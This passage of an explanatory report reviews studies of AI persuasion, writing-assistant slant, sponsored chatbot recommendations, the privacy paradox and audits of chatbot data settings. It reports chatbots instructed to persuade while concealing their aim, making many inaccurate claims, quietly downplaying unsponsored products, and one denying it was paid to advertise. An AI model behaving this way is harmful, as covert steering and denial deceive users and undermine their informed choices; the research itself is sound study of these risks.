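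Under this definition, manipulation doesn't depend on whether the result is good. An assistant that secretly steers Ana towards healthier dinners manipulates her, while a campaign chatbot that argues openly and honestly for a terrible policy does not. A definition based on results would require knowing what Ana would want on reflection, which nobody can observe directly. The definition leaves out slants that nobody intended, such as those a model picks up from its training data or from users who reward agreement, even though Ana hasn't consented to them either.

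People can agree in advance to something they won't notice at the time. Volunteers in a drug trial, for example, agree that they may get a placebo. Ana could accept a free assistant that promotes its sponsors' products. How well such an agreement protects her depends on whether users can spot the promotion and whether knowing about it in advance makes them less susceptible, and researchers have now measured both.

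### Political conversations

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes, either with another person or with OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person without it. Without the information, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a person.

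This experiment doesn't establish that AI persuades by exploiting personal data, though news of the result encouraged that idea. The original article reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without it, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The data raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with a margin of error running from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase.

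About three in four people who debated GPT-4 realised that it was an AI. This doesn't seem to have protected them from being persuaded, since people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than those who thought it was human. They may have guessed that it was an AI from the quality of its arguments.

Much larger experiments found that personal data makes AI only a little more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how much various changes added to the model's persuasive effect.

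| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using a version of GPT-4o with newer post-training (the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds) | 3.5 |

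An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, also found no advantage in tailoring GPT-4's written messages to the reader. But these experiments used only a short profile of each person and, at most, a few sentences about their views. An assistant with a year of Ana's conversations in memory has much more information about her, and might make better use of it.

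The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, some of it wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may have been a by-product, since telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. In the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. At two minutes per claim, Ana would need about 44 minutes to check them all.

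*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also found that the amount of text mattered. AI shifted people's views 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the AI had to write at the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

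### What a warning has to say

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to make clear that they are AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether this disclosure helps. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about issues on which AI had proved persuasive before. It was instructed to persuade people with facts and not to reveal that goal, so it was manipulating them, though largely with information.

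The chatbot moved people 12.6 points towards its position without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label, which is practically the same. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but 98% of those who never saw one also knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added little information.

A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. For them the shift was only 6.3 points. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier. The disclosure reduced the shift even though everyone already knew that a campaign promoting the policy had set up the chat.

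A more general warning can also work. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that chatbots may present one side of an issue. This reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by nearly half. In the second of their two experiments, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. The warnings didn't significantly reduce participants' general trust in AI.

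These results are encouraging for consent as a safeguard, but about half of the influence remained. Some of that may be ordinary persuasion, since a person can know that someone is trying to convince her and still find the argument good. The warnings may also have removed some influence that wasn't bad, by making people more sceptical of true claims as well as false ones. Neither experiment tested whether people got better at telling true claims from false ones.

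Participants also read the warning just before a single conversation. If Ana saw it every day, she might soon give it as little attention as she gives a cookie banner. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that the effect may weaken with repetition. A disclosure of purpose also depends on the company telling the truth, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### Writing suggestions

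Someone who uses a writing assistant may think it is only saving her some typing, whereas people who talk to a political chatbot know the subject is politics. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds of them had an assistant, based on the older model GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured social media for half of these people and criticised it for the other half.

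People who wrote posts with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the side it favoured as people who wrote without one. The effect was larger among people who wrote quickly, as one would expect if they accepted suggestions without much thought, but it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes. It also appeared in a later survey, in which 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

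Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. People therefore seem less likely to notice an assistant's bias when they share it.

A larger study from 2026 found similar results on other topics. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the information scientist Mor Naaman and colleagues had more than 2,500 people write about questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Biased suggestions shifted people's views by almost half a point on a five-point scale, and views shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

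Orchinik and Rand's warning that the chatbot might have a motive helped, but a disclaimer like ChatGPT's, which tells users that it can make mistakes, didn't. This difference makes sense because a person who expects mistakes will look for a wrong date or an invented quotation, and a one-sided essay may contain neither.

People sometimes keep an assistant's changes even after learning their effects. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, asked 2,939 people to write about politics with and without AI. Readers thought the writers were more opinionated, more competent and more privileged when AI had helped. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them. Knowingly preferring a text is much better evidence of consent than failing to notice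 its slant. However, the writers were accepting the prose and the distortions together, and might have preferred equally good prose that didn't distort their opinions.

### Sponsored answers

On a search page, an advertisement is a separate item that the reader can skip. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that an assistant under commercial instructions may instead change which products it mentions and how it describes them and their rivals, so there is no separate advertisement to label.

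An early test, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), had 179 people use a chatbot and put product placements in its answers to all but a comparison group. Most people who received the placements noticed products or brands, but fewer realised these were advertising, and some mistook the links for references. About half of those whose answers carried a "sponsored" icon said they hadn't noticed it. The disclosure still lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their willingness to follow its suggestions. Each version had only about 30 users, so the exact figures are uncertain.

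Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. The table's last column gives the share of books people named as promoted that really were, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

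| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 41% | 10% |

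When the chatbot tried to persuade people without a label, only 22% of them noticed any bias. Instructing the chatbot to hide its persuasion made it less persuasive, but it still sold sponsored books at nearly twice the rate of the search page.

With the warning and labels, the share of people who chose a sponsored book was about six percentage points lower, which could be due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out a reduction of about twelve points, but even then, nearly half of people would choose a sponsored book. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where disclosure changed people's opinions of AI-generated content more readily than what they selected or shared.

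When Salvi and colleagues later explained the whole experiment and offered people a second chance to swap their book for a dollar, the share keeping the book fell by five percentage points, both among people who had seen labels and among those who hadn't. People in the labelled group apparently learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels. This is evidence against the possibility that they had taken the labels into account and liked the books anyway.

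A likely reason is that the labels marked the sponsored books, while the chatbot's influence was most closely tied to how it treated the alternatives. It added caveats to them or described them so briefly that they sounded dull. A "Sponsored" label gives Ana reason to doubt the praise for one book, but not the faint criticism of the other four. The political warnings, by contrast, cast doubt on everything the chatbot wrote. People also usually have some opinion on a political issue before the conversation starts, but may have none about a book they have never heard of.

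Before the explanation, people who had been steered kept their book instead of the dollar about as often as everyone else. This is weak evidence that the promotion did no harm, though a company might cite it as such. The experiment picked the sponsored books at random, so on average they were as suitable as the others, whereas real sponsors may pay most to promote products that people wouldn't otherwise choose. A satisfied buyer also can't know about the better product that the assistant played down.

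### The answer as a default

Suppose Ana asks for a hotel in Lisbon, and the assistant recommends one and mentions only two others. She can accept the recommendation with no further effort, but to check it she would have to read about other hotels. The recommendation therefore works much like a default set by the assistant or whoever instructs it.

Position alone may matter less than one would expect. In the book experiment, listing sponsored books first in the chat raised their share from the 20% expected by chance to only 27%. The descriptions mattered far more. When instructed to promote sponsored books, the chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

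People may also give an assistant's recommendation more weight than it deserves. Some employees seem to take a default pension fund as advice, and an assistant's recommendation actually is advice. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment with 407 people on a fictional matter they knew nothing about. Participants were more likely to be persuaded by an AI assistant, and to defer to it, than they were with an expert, even when the assistant had not tailored its answer to them.

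Omissions are the hardest to notice. The writers in *Reactive Writers* (2026) accepted only ideas they agreed with, so each choice looked like their own. But they were choosing among the ideas an opinionated assistant had presented and could not evaluate the ones it left out. The book experiment didn't test this, because people could always see the alternatives. Ana's answer would look the same whether the assistant left out a hotel because its owner hasn't paid, because it remembers that she dislikes noise, or because the hotel is bad.

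An assistant can't avoid this role, since every answer has to put something first and leave something out, but it doesn't have to hide its reasons. If Ana asks why it recommended a hotel, and the hotel paid for the recommendation, a truthful answer would let her discount it. One participant in *Ads that Talk Back* complained that the chatbot, when asked, had denied being paid to advertise.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table could defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table probably makes it harder to praise one option at length and dismiss the others in a few words. But this protects only users who suspect a problem and think to ask. An assistant that compared products in a table by default would protect other users too, if the company that profits from the sponsorship were willing to build it.

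### Good arguments and lasting effects

Persuasion can leave people better informed. Orchinik and Rand cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to persuade people in 2025, 81% of the models' claims were still accurate. It is reasonable to change one's mind because of a true and relevant fact, so a warning that made people dismiss such arguments could leave them with worse beliefs. Orchinik and Rand tested their warning only on political opinions, where both sides usually have some valid arguments.

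This is a good reason not to restrict all persuasion, but it doesn't justify hiding it. An assistant can present the evidence against a conspiracy theory and also tell the user that it is trying to change their mind.

Another objection is that changes of opinion in an experiment may soon fade. In the 2025 political experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, which is a substantial loss but still a lot to keep from a conversation of about nine minutes. Fading matters less when an assistant influences a choice of book or hotel, because the effect needs to last only until the person pays.

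The opinions people give in a survey may also not affect what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured action by asking people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised signing by 13 and 20 percentage points, compared with a neutral conversation. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI seems mostly to have moved them to act on views they already held.

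Telling the AI to concentrate on information about the issue changed people's opinions more than any other instruction did, but it produced the fewest signatures, though still many. A warning that halves the change in people's opinions would therefore not necessarily halve the change in what they do.

Signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers paid people to have these conversations. Most people might ignore a campaign's chatbot or leave after one message, which is a strong reason to doubt that political chatbots will shift elections by as much as the experiments suggest. This doubt applies less to assistants like Ana's, because she already asks hers for help with letters and shopping, so whoever writes its instructions doesn't need to win her attention first. However, researchers told the AI to take a side in most of these experiments, so the results measure what such instructions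 can achieve, not how often companies give them.

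## Surveys against behaviour: the privacy paradox

Most of the experiments so far recorded what people did. In surveys, many people say privacy matters a great deal to them, yet the same people often give personal information to a shop or website for very little in return. Researchers call this gap the privacy paradox. It matters for Ana's assistant because surveys suggest the company should collect much less than she lets it, while her behaviour suggests she doesn't much mind.

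### The first tests

*The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) describes one of the earliest tests, a study from 2000 in which Sarah Spiekermann and colleagues had people shop online with an animated sales chatbot. The chatbot asked many personal questions without good reason, and participants had signed an agreement that let an unnamed buyer have their data. Most participants, including many who had said they cared about privacy, still disclosed enough in a single session for a fairly revealing profile.

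The name "privacy paradox" caught on after a 2007 article by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne. They found that people disclosed more information than they had intended to. Comparing behaviour with intentions is a stricter test than comparing it with general attitudes, because the intention and the action concern the same sort of request.

In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment that they first described in 2017. They built it into the launch of digital wallets for thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A small reward sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. The site featured the wallets in random order, and that order affected which one students adopted, often against their stated preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information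 also made students more willing to give up private data.

In a German experiment that Solove describes, people could buy the same DVD from two online shops. One charged a euro less but asked for their date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for their year of birth and favourite colour. Three-quarters of the participants had said they were very strongly interested in data protection, and nearly all of them bought from the cheaper shop.

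### What people pay and what they demand

If behaviour reveals how much people value their privacy, it should reveal roughly the same value however a researcher sets up the choice. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) tested this with 349 women at a shopping centre near Pittsburgh. For filling in a survey about spending, most of them could have either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that let the researchers link purchases to their names. Some women received one card and could swap it for the other, while others chose between the two.

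| How the choice began | Took the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| She already had the anonymous card | 52% |
| She had neither, and read about the anonymous card first | 42% |
| She had neither, and read about the identified card first | 27% |
| She already had the identified card | 10% |

Every woman counted in the table could leave with either an anonymous $10 card or a traceable $12 card. To swap, she only had to drop her card into one bin and take the other kind from the bin beside it. The women seem to have understood the choice, since 96% of a separate group took the anonymous card when it was the one worth $12.

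Suppose nobody would give up a card just because she already had it. Then about 10% of the women would have taken the anonymous card whichever they started with, about 48% would have taken the extra $2, and the other 42% would have kept whatever they had. A company that started everyone with the identified card could truthfully report that nine in ten customers wouldn't give up $2 for anonymity, but if it had started them with the anonymous card, half wouldn't have sold it for $2. The groups had only 60 to 80 women each, so these shares are rough, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be chance.

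People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Acquisti and colleagues estimate that the ratio between these two amounts was about 5.5 for the privacy of these cards, compared with an average of 2.9 for ordinary goods. In *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, Winegar and Sunstein (2019) found an even larger gap in a survey of 2,416 Americans. The median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would want $80 a month to allow access to it.

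That survey involved no real payments, and some of the answers may have been protests. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor whom Acquisti and colleagues quote, suggests that sellers name a high price to signal that their dignity isn't for sale, while buyers name a low one because they don't accept that they should have to pay. The same person could sincerely give both answers. If so, whether Ana buys a paid plan that promises not to train on her chats would be very weak evidence of how much she minds the training, because she might refuse to buy it on principle.

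### Do people simply care little?

The simplest explanation for the paradox is that people exaggerate their concern in surveys, where exaggerating has no consequences, and that their behaviour shows how much they value privacy. Some commentators therefore argue that governments should regulate privacy less. Solove cites a study of Gmail by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler that seems to fit this explanation. People rated automated scanning of their email 7.6 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay anything for a service without it, and the median amount they would pay was $15 a year.

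However, this question was about paying for privacy, which is when people look least concerned about it. Indifference can't explain why half of the women who had an anonymous gift card turned down $2 to give up that anonymity.

People also protect their privacy in many ways that these studies don't count. In *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?*, Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti (2023) asked 255 Americans about ten everyday protective behaviours each, drawn from a longer list. The vast majority said they did most of their ten. Three days later, 73 of them answered questions about their attitudes, and most dismissed privacy concerns in some respect while also reporting behaviour that protected their privacy. Some said they did these things for other reasons, as someone might close an office door to keep out noise. The participants were paid survey-takers describing their own behaviour, so the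 exact shares may not hold for the public.

Colnago and colleagues give a famous example of the same mismatch. In 2009, after the American judge Antonin Scalia seemed to belittle worries about online privacy, a law professor had his students compile a dossier on Scalia from the internet, including his home address and his wife's private email address. Scalia said the exercise was legal but showed "abominably poor judgment".

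The view that people place little value on privacy may still be right about particular pieces of information. Few people have much to fear, for example, from a DVD shop that knows their birthday. But the view is a poor account of privacy in general.

### Misjudgement and delay

Perhaps people care about privacy but don't know, or don't think about, what they are giving away. If so, information should change what they do, and sometimes it does. *Now that you mention it* (Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues, 2016) reports two online survey experiments that highlighted positive or negative aspects of online privacy. Participants became more cautious about disclosing identifying information, apparently because they had not been thinking about privacy before.

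But Athey and colleagues found that giving the students more information about the trade-offs didn't make them less likely to act against their stated preferences. Solove also cites a 2019 study of phone apps in which participants with technical backgrounds, who knew more than most people about the risks, still wouldn't spend the money or effort to protect themselves. People answering a survey about privacy already have their attention on it, which may be why a reminder worked on them and not on students who were trying to set up a wallet.

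The delay before the harm occurs explains these results better than ignorance does. Someone with present bias, which economists use to explain late pension saving, could agree that the harm is serious and still take the immediate reward, and learning more about the harm wouldn't make it come sooner. The same bias would explain Norberg, Horne and Horne's result, since people would be more careful when planning a disclosure than when making it. The participants may also simply have overestimated how careful they would be, as people often do when predicting their own behaviour.

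### Resignation

A person may care about privacy and understand the risks, but think that nothing she does will make much difference. Solove considers this rational, because nobody can keep track of how thousands of organisations will combine a person's data over the years. He cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which most Americans felt they had little control over the data that companies and the government collected about them.

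Resignation can make people seem to value privacy very little. Suppose Ana would pay $50 a year to keep her home address away from anyone who might misuse it, but twenty companies already have it. Withholding it from the twenty-first would protect her very little, so she might sensibly hand it over for a dollar. An economist who took that dollar as the value of her address would underestimate it by a factor of fifty. The economist could reasonably infer that Ana doesn't want to fill in one more opt-out form, but not that she would be indifferent to a law that protected her address everywhere.

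The gift-card experiment gives some support to this reading. Acquisti and colleagues suggest a possible vicious circle in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less, give more of it away, and then feel they have even less. But their experiment measured only a single choice, so the circle remains a conjecture.

Resignation is hard to test because it can explain almost any failure to act. Refusing to tell the DVD shop their monthly income would have worked immediately and cost people one euro, yet they didn't refuse. They may have seen no point because so many others had the same data, but an explanation like that is always available. A better test would offer people one choice that covered all companies at once. Both sides of the European argument over browser signals expect that far more people would refuse tracking if a single setting let them. That result would be consistent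 with resignation, but also with people merely finding cookie banners tedious.

### Is there a paradox at all?

Solove rejects the question because stated views and behaviour concern different things. People who say they value privacy are expressing a general view, which may include the privacy of others and the right to choose. When they give an online shop their income, they are judging the risk of one disclosure to one recipient. They can value privacy highly and still think this disclosure is safe, especially in Europe, where the law restricts what the shop may do with the information.

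Solove points to a study of social-media profiles by Zeynep Tufekci. Many participants shared their religion, politics and sexual orientation, but women were more guarded than men about their phone numbers. The odds that a man would list his number were three times the odds for a woman, presumably because women expected more unwanted calls. They were managing a risk they could easily imagine, which a question about their concern for "online privacy" would not have revealed.

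This explains many of the early results, since researchers often compared a vague question with a very specific act, but it explains others less well. Colnago and colleagues point out that gaps also appear when the attitude and the behaviour are both specific. People's attitudes to the privacy of apps didn't predict which apps they downloaded, and their concerns about public posts didn't match what they posted. The intentions in the 2007 study were specific too. Colnago and colleagues think much of the dispute is about the word "paradox", which can mean a real contradiction or an apparent one. Whether a gap exists, and why, matters more for policy than what it is called.

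Solove answers that people judge risks in the moment, so the same person might judge the same disclosure differently on another day, depending on what was on her mind. This is believable, but it weakens the evidence from surveys as well as from behaviour. If Ana's choice about training reflects her mood on the evening she installed the assistant, her answer to a survey about training may also reflect her mood.

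### Contextual integrity

Solove draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose theory of contextual integrity explains more exactly what people might be objecting to. On this view, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, not that it stays secret or even under that person's control. If a patient tells her doctor about a miscarriage, the doctor may tell a specialist. Giving the same information to the patient's employer would break the norms of medicine and violate her privacy.

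The theory removes some of the apparent contradictions. Ana can tell an assistant about her landlord because she wants help with a letter, and still object when the same facts determine which advertisements she sees. Her disclosure shows only that she accepted the first of these information flows. The theory also suggests that survey questions would be more useful if they named the information, who receives it and what they may do with it, instead of asking "How concerned are you about privacy?"

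It is harder to apply to assistants than to doctors, because chats have no settled norms yet. Ana may treat a chat as a consultation, a diary or a search box, and each has different rules about who else may see it. Norms can also change to match what companies do. If companies train on chats for long enough, people may come to expect it, and the practice would then be acceptable under a theory that relied only on existing expectations.

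### What people expect of a chatbot

Surveys suggest that many people want strict limits on what chatbot companies do with their health information. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,000 adults by Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. In that survey, 45% thought that chatbot companies should never store health information, and only 5% accepted its sale or sharing for purposes that affect the consumer, such as targeted advertising.

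Yet in a survey of nearly 4,000 American consumers by the consulting firm Deloitte, which Christakis also cites, 62% of those who used generative AI said they would discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. They also named privacy and security as the main condition for trusting the technology.

The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between their results may not be another case of the paradox. Even one person could give both answers without contradicting herself. She may want advice about a symptom without the company keeping a record, much as she would want a pharmacist to answer her question and then forget it. The 45% might also shrink if the question mentioned what storage is for, since someone who says "never store" may still want an assistant to remember that she is allergic to penicillin.

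People do tell chatbots a good deal about their health. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated for research. An AI model labelled 21% of the conversations as containing personal health information, defined broadly to include diet, exercise and sleep. It rated 3.6% of conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk, for reasons such as stigmatised conditions or identifying details. People who will donate their whole chat history are probably less worried about privacy than most, so other users may disclose less.

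These disclosures don't show that the donors cared little about their privacy. Zaman and Hoque note that doctors are scarce and expensive for many people in these countries, so a free chatbot may be their only quick source of medical advice. A person who describes her symptoms to it because she can't afford a clinic has made a reasonable choice among poor options, and that choice doesn't show what she would do if she had a doctor.

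### Mistaken beliefs

Behaviour is also a poor guide to preferences when people are wrong about what they are choosing. Zaman and Hoque cite research in which most users assumed their disclosures would stay within a single chat, though an assistant with memory may carry them into others. Someone who types a diagnosis under that assumption has agreed to discuss it in one chat without considering that it might become a lasting record.

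According to Christakis, a British study found that 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. That figure depends on what the researchers counted as basic, but other findings support the general point. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) cites studies in which many users didn't know they could opt out of training or didn't understand how opting out worked.

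Mistakes can also make people too worried. One of the computer-science students in Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' own study believed that ChatGPT stored sensitive details for ever in a database, and that any other user could extract them with the right questions. The student confused the company's stored chats, which other users can't search, with the model, which may repeat some of what it learned in training. Because mistakes run in both directions, a researcher can't correct for them by assuming that everyone wants more protection than they choose.

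### Privacy tools inside a chatbot

If people care about privacy but forget about it while they work, a tool that appears at the right moment should help. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested one with ten computer-science students. Each student did two sessions of ordinary tasks, such as drafting emails and searching contracts, on an imitation of ChatGPT. The researchers asked the students to treat the invented personal details in the task materials as real, but didn't tell them the study was about privacy.

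In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing a name, address, phone number, email address, date of birth or social security number. It listed each detail and let the student replace it with a label, a vaguer version or a fake. It also offered shortcuts to the settings for training and memory, and answers to common questions about privacy. Students could ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

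Before the sessions, all ten students said they could protect sensitive information by leaving it out of a chat. In the first session, without the panel, eight showed no sign of thinking about this and disclosed most of the details. In the second, most students used the panel to remove or disguise most of those details. At least a week later, all ten mentioned masking individual details as a way to protect information, compared with three before the sessions.

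The panel therefore seems to have taught most of the students a technique they hadn't thought of. They probably learned it by using it, since only two of them opened the answers to common questions and only one read any. A reminder with an easy action attached seems to have been what helped. This fits the wallet experiment, where small differences in convenience had a large effect and information had little.

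Whether the students were acting on their own preferences is less clear. The panel always came in the second session and there was no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from practice. Students could also guess fairly easily from a panel about privacy what the researchers hoped to see, particularly with a researcher on the video call. The details in the first session didn't belong to a real person, so students had little reason to protect them. Ten participants are also far too few to estimate how well the design works, though they are enough to find problems with it.

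Three students at first thought the panel had already disguised the details it flagged, a mistake that could lead someone to send what she meant to hide. Two found the repeated interruptions tedious, especially when the panel flagged names they didn't consider sensitive. Approval fatigue would probably make the tedium worse over months of use. Some students also sent flagged details on purpose because they thought the chatbot needed them for a good answer. These choices are much better evidence of what the students wanted than anything they did in the first session, because they had seen the details and could have removed them with a click or two.

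The result also doesn't distinguish delay from resignation. The panel made protection easier, which should help people who keep putting it off, and visibly effective, which should help people who had given up.

### What neither can settle alone

Whether a regulator should use the $5 or the $80 from Winegar and Sunstein's survey depends on who has the right to Ana's data. The $5 applies if the company is entitled to the data unless she buys it back, and the $80 applies if the data is hers until she sells it. Collecting more data would make both figures more precise but would not settle who has the right, because people's answers and purchases already depend on how someone else has assigned it.

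Ana's preferences also cannot settle what should happen to other people's information. The students in the wallet experiment gave away their friends' privacy, and Ana's letter contains facts about her landlord, who has not consented. She might express some concern for him in a survey, but her settings show only what she was willing to do about it.

Researchers could learn more about what Ana wants for her own data by studying her survey answers and behaviour together. They could ask her about one use of one kind of information, see what she does, explain what the company did with it, and let her change her mind. If she said she disliked her data being used for training, but left the setting on because she had never found it and turned it off once shown it, her survey answer would have been the better guide. Her behaviour would have been the better guide if she left the setting on after an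 explanation she understood. Even then, the initial setting might have influenced her final choice, as it did for the employees in the Afghan savings lottery.

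## Audits of settings for training, retention and advertising

What we can infer about Ana's wishes from her unchanged settings depends partly on which defaults the company chose and how hard it made them to change. Auditors check both by reading privacy policies and clicking through the product as a user would. They can establish what a company promises and which choices it offers, but not whether it deletes chats or keeps them out of training as promised.

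### How the audits work

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) studied six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened a new account with each chatbot to collect anything else a user would see. They labelled by hand the practices described in the resulting 28 documents, and a second team member checked each person's labels.

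Labelling a company's default takes some judgement. King and colleagues found that all six companies appear to train on chats by default, but their table lists Amazon as "not specified". Amazon's privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon might review and keep users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". It is reasonable to read this as training by default, but the evidence is weaker than for OpenAI, which openly describes training on chats.

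Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. The audit used help pages, settings screens and company blogs as well as privacy policies, which often omit important details. Where the wording was unclear, Christakis recorded that as a finding instead of guessing. For example, DeepSeek mentioned a right to opt out of training but didn't clearly describe where to do it or what happens by default. Christakis still concludes that every major provider trains on consumer chats by default, which is slightly stronger than the evidence on DeepSeek supports.

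Both audits concern ordinary consumer accounts. Companies usually leave business customers' chats out of training unless the customer opts in, so an employer gets this protection by default, while Ana has to find it for herself, which can be hard. King and colleagues needed six documents to piece together OpenAI's practices alone.

Ana might ask the assistant instead of checking the settings page. Christakis asked all five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas would reach other users. Each first described the risk as very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out of training or disguising details. Claude described its own settings accurately, but chatbots sometimes invent such information, so Ana would still have to check the settings page.

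### Current settings

The table gives the most recent published information on five assistants. The details for ChatGPT and Claude come mainly from company help pages, including OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* The details for Gemini and Grok come mostly from Christakis, and the details for Meta AI from King and colleagues and from Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026). Companies change these settings often, so the older entries are more likely to be out of date.

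| Assistant | Training on chats | How to refuse | Retention | Human review | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (mid-2026) | On by default | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | Chats stay in the history either way; temporary chats up to 30 days | Yes, for safety, support and improving models | On the Free and Go plans |
| Claude (mid-2026) | On unless switched off; new users see the switch at sign-up | Turn off the switch in the privacy settings, or use an incognito chat | Up to 5 years with training on; 30 days with it off, as explained below | Yes, mainly for safety; flagged chats kept up to 2 years | None |
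| Gemini (February 2026) | On by default | Turn off "Keep Activity", or use a temporary chat | 18 months by default (2025 figure); up to 72 hours with activity off | Yes; reviewed chats kept up to 3 years | None in the Gemini app |
| Grok (February 2026) | On by default | Turn off training in the settings, or use a private chat | Private chats about 30 days | Yes, for safety, legal reasons and improving models | None disclosed in the chat |
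| Meta AI (2025; advertising 2026) | On by default | No clear route | No fixed limit | Yes, by contractors | Meta uses chats to personalise ads on its services |

Meta has told users that it doesn't personalise ads using conversations about certain sensitive topics, including health, politics and religion. It has also begun to offer an "Incognito Chat", which it says stores nothing. Of the six companies King and colleagues studied, only Microsoft said it removes details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training on them.

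The settings increasingly cover more than chats. Axios reports that in July 2026 Google announced it would train on photos and other material that people upload through Search unless they opt out. A month later OpenAI announced Computer History, which lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses if the person turns it on. Claude's training setting covers data that Anthropic collects when people use Claude in the Chrome browser. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the setting doesn't cover the raw contents of a connected account such as Google Drive unless someone copies them into the chat.

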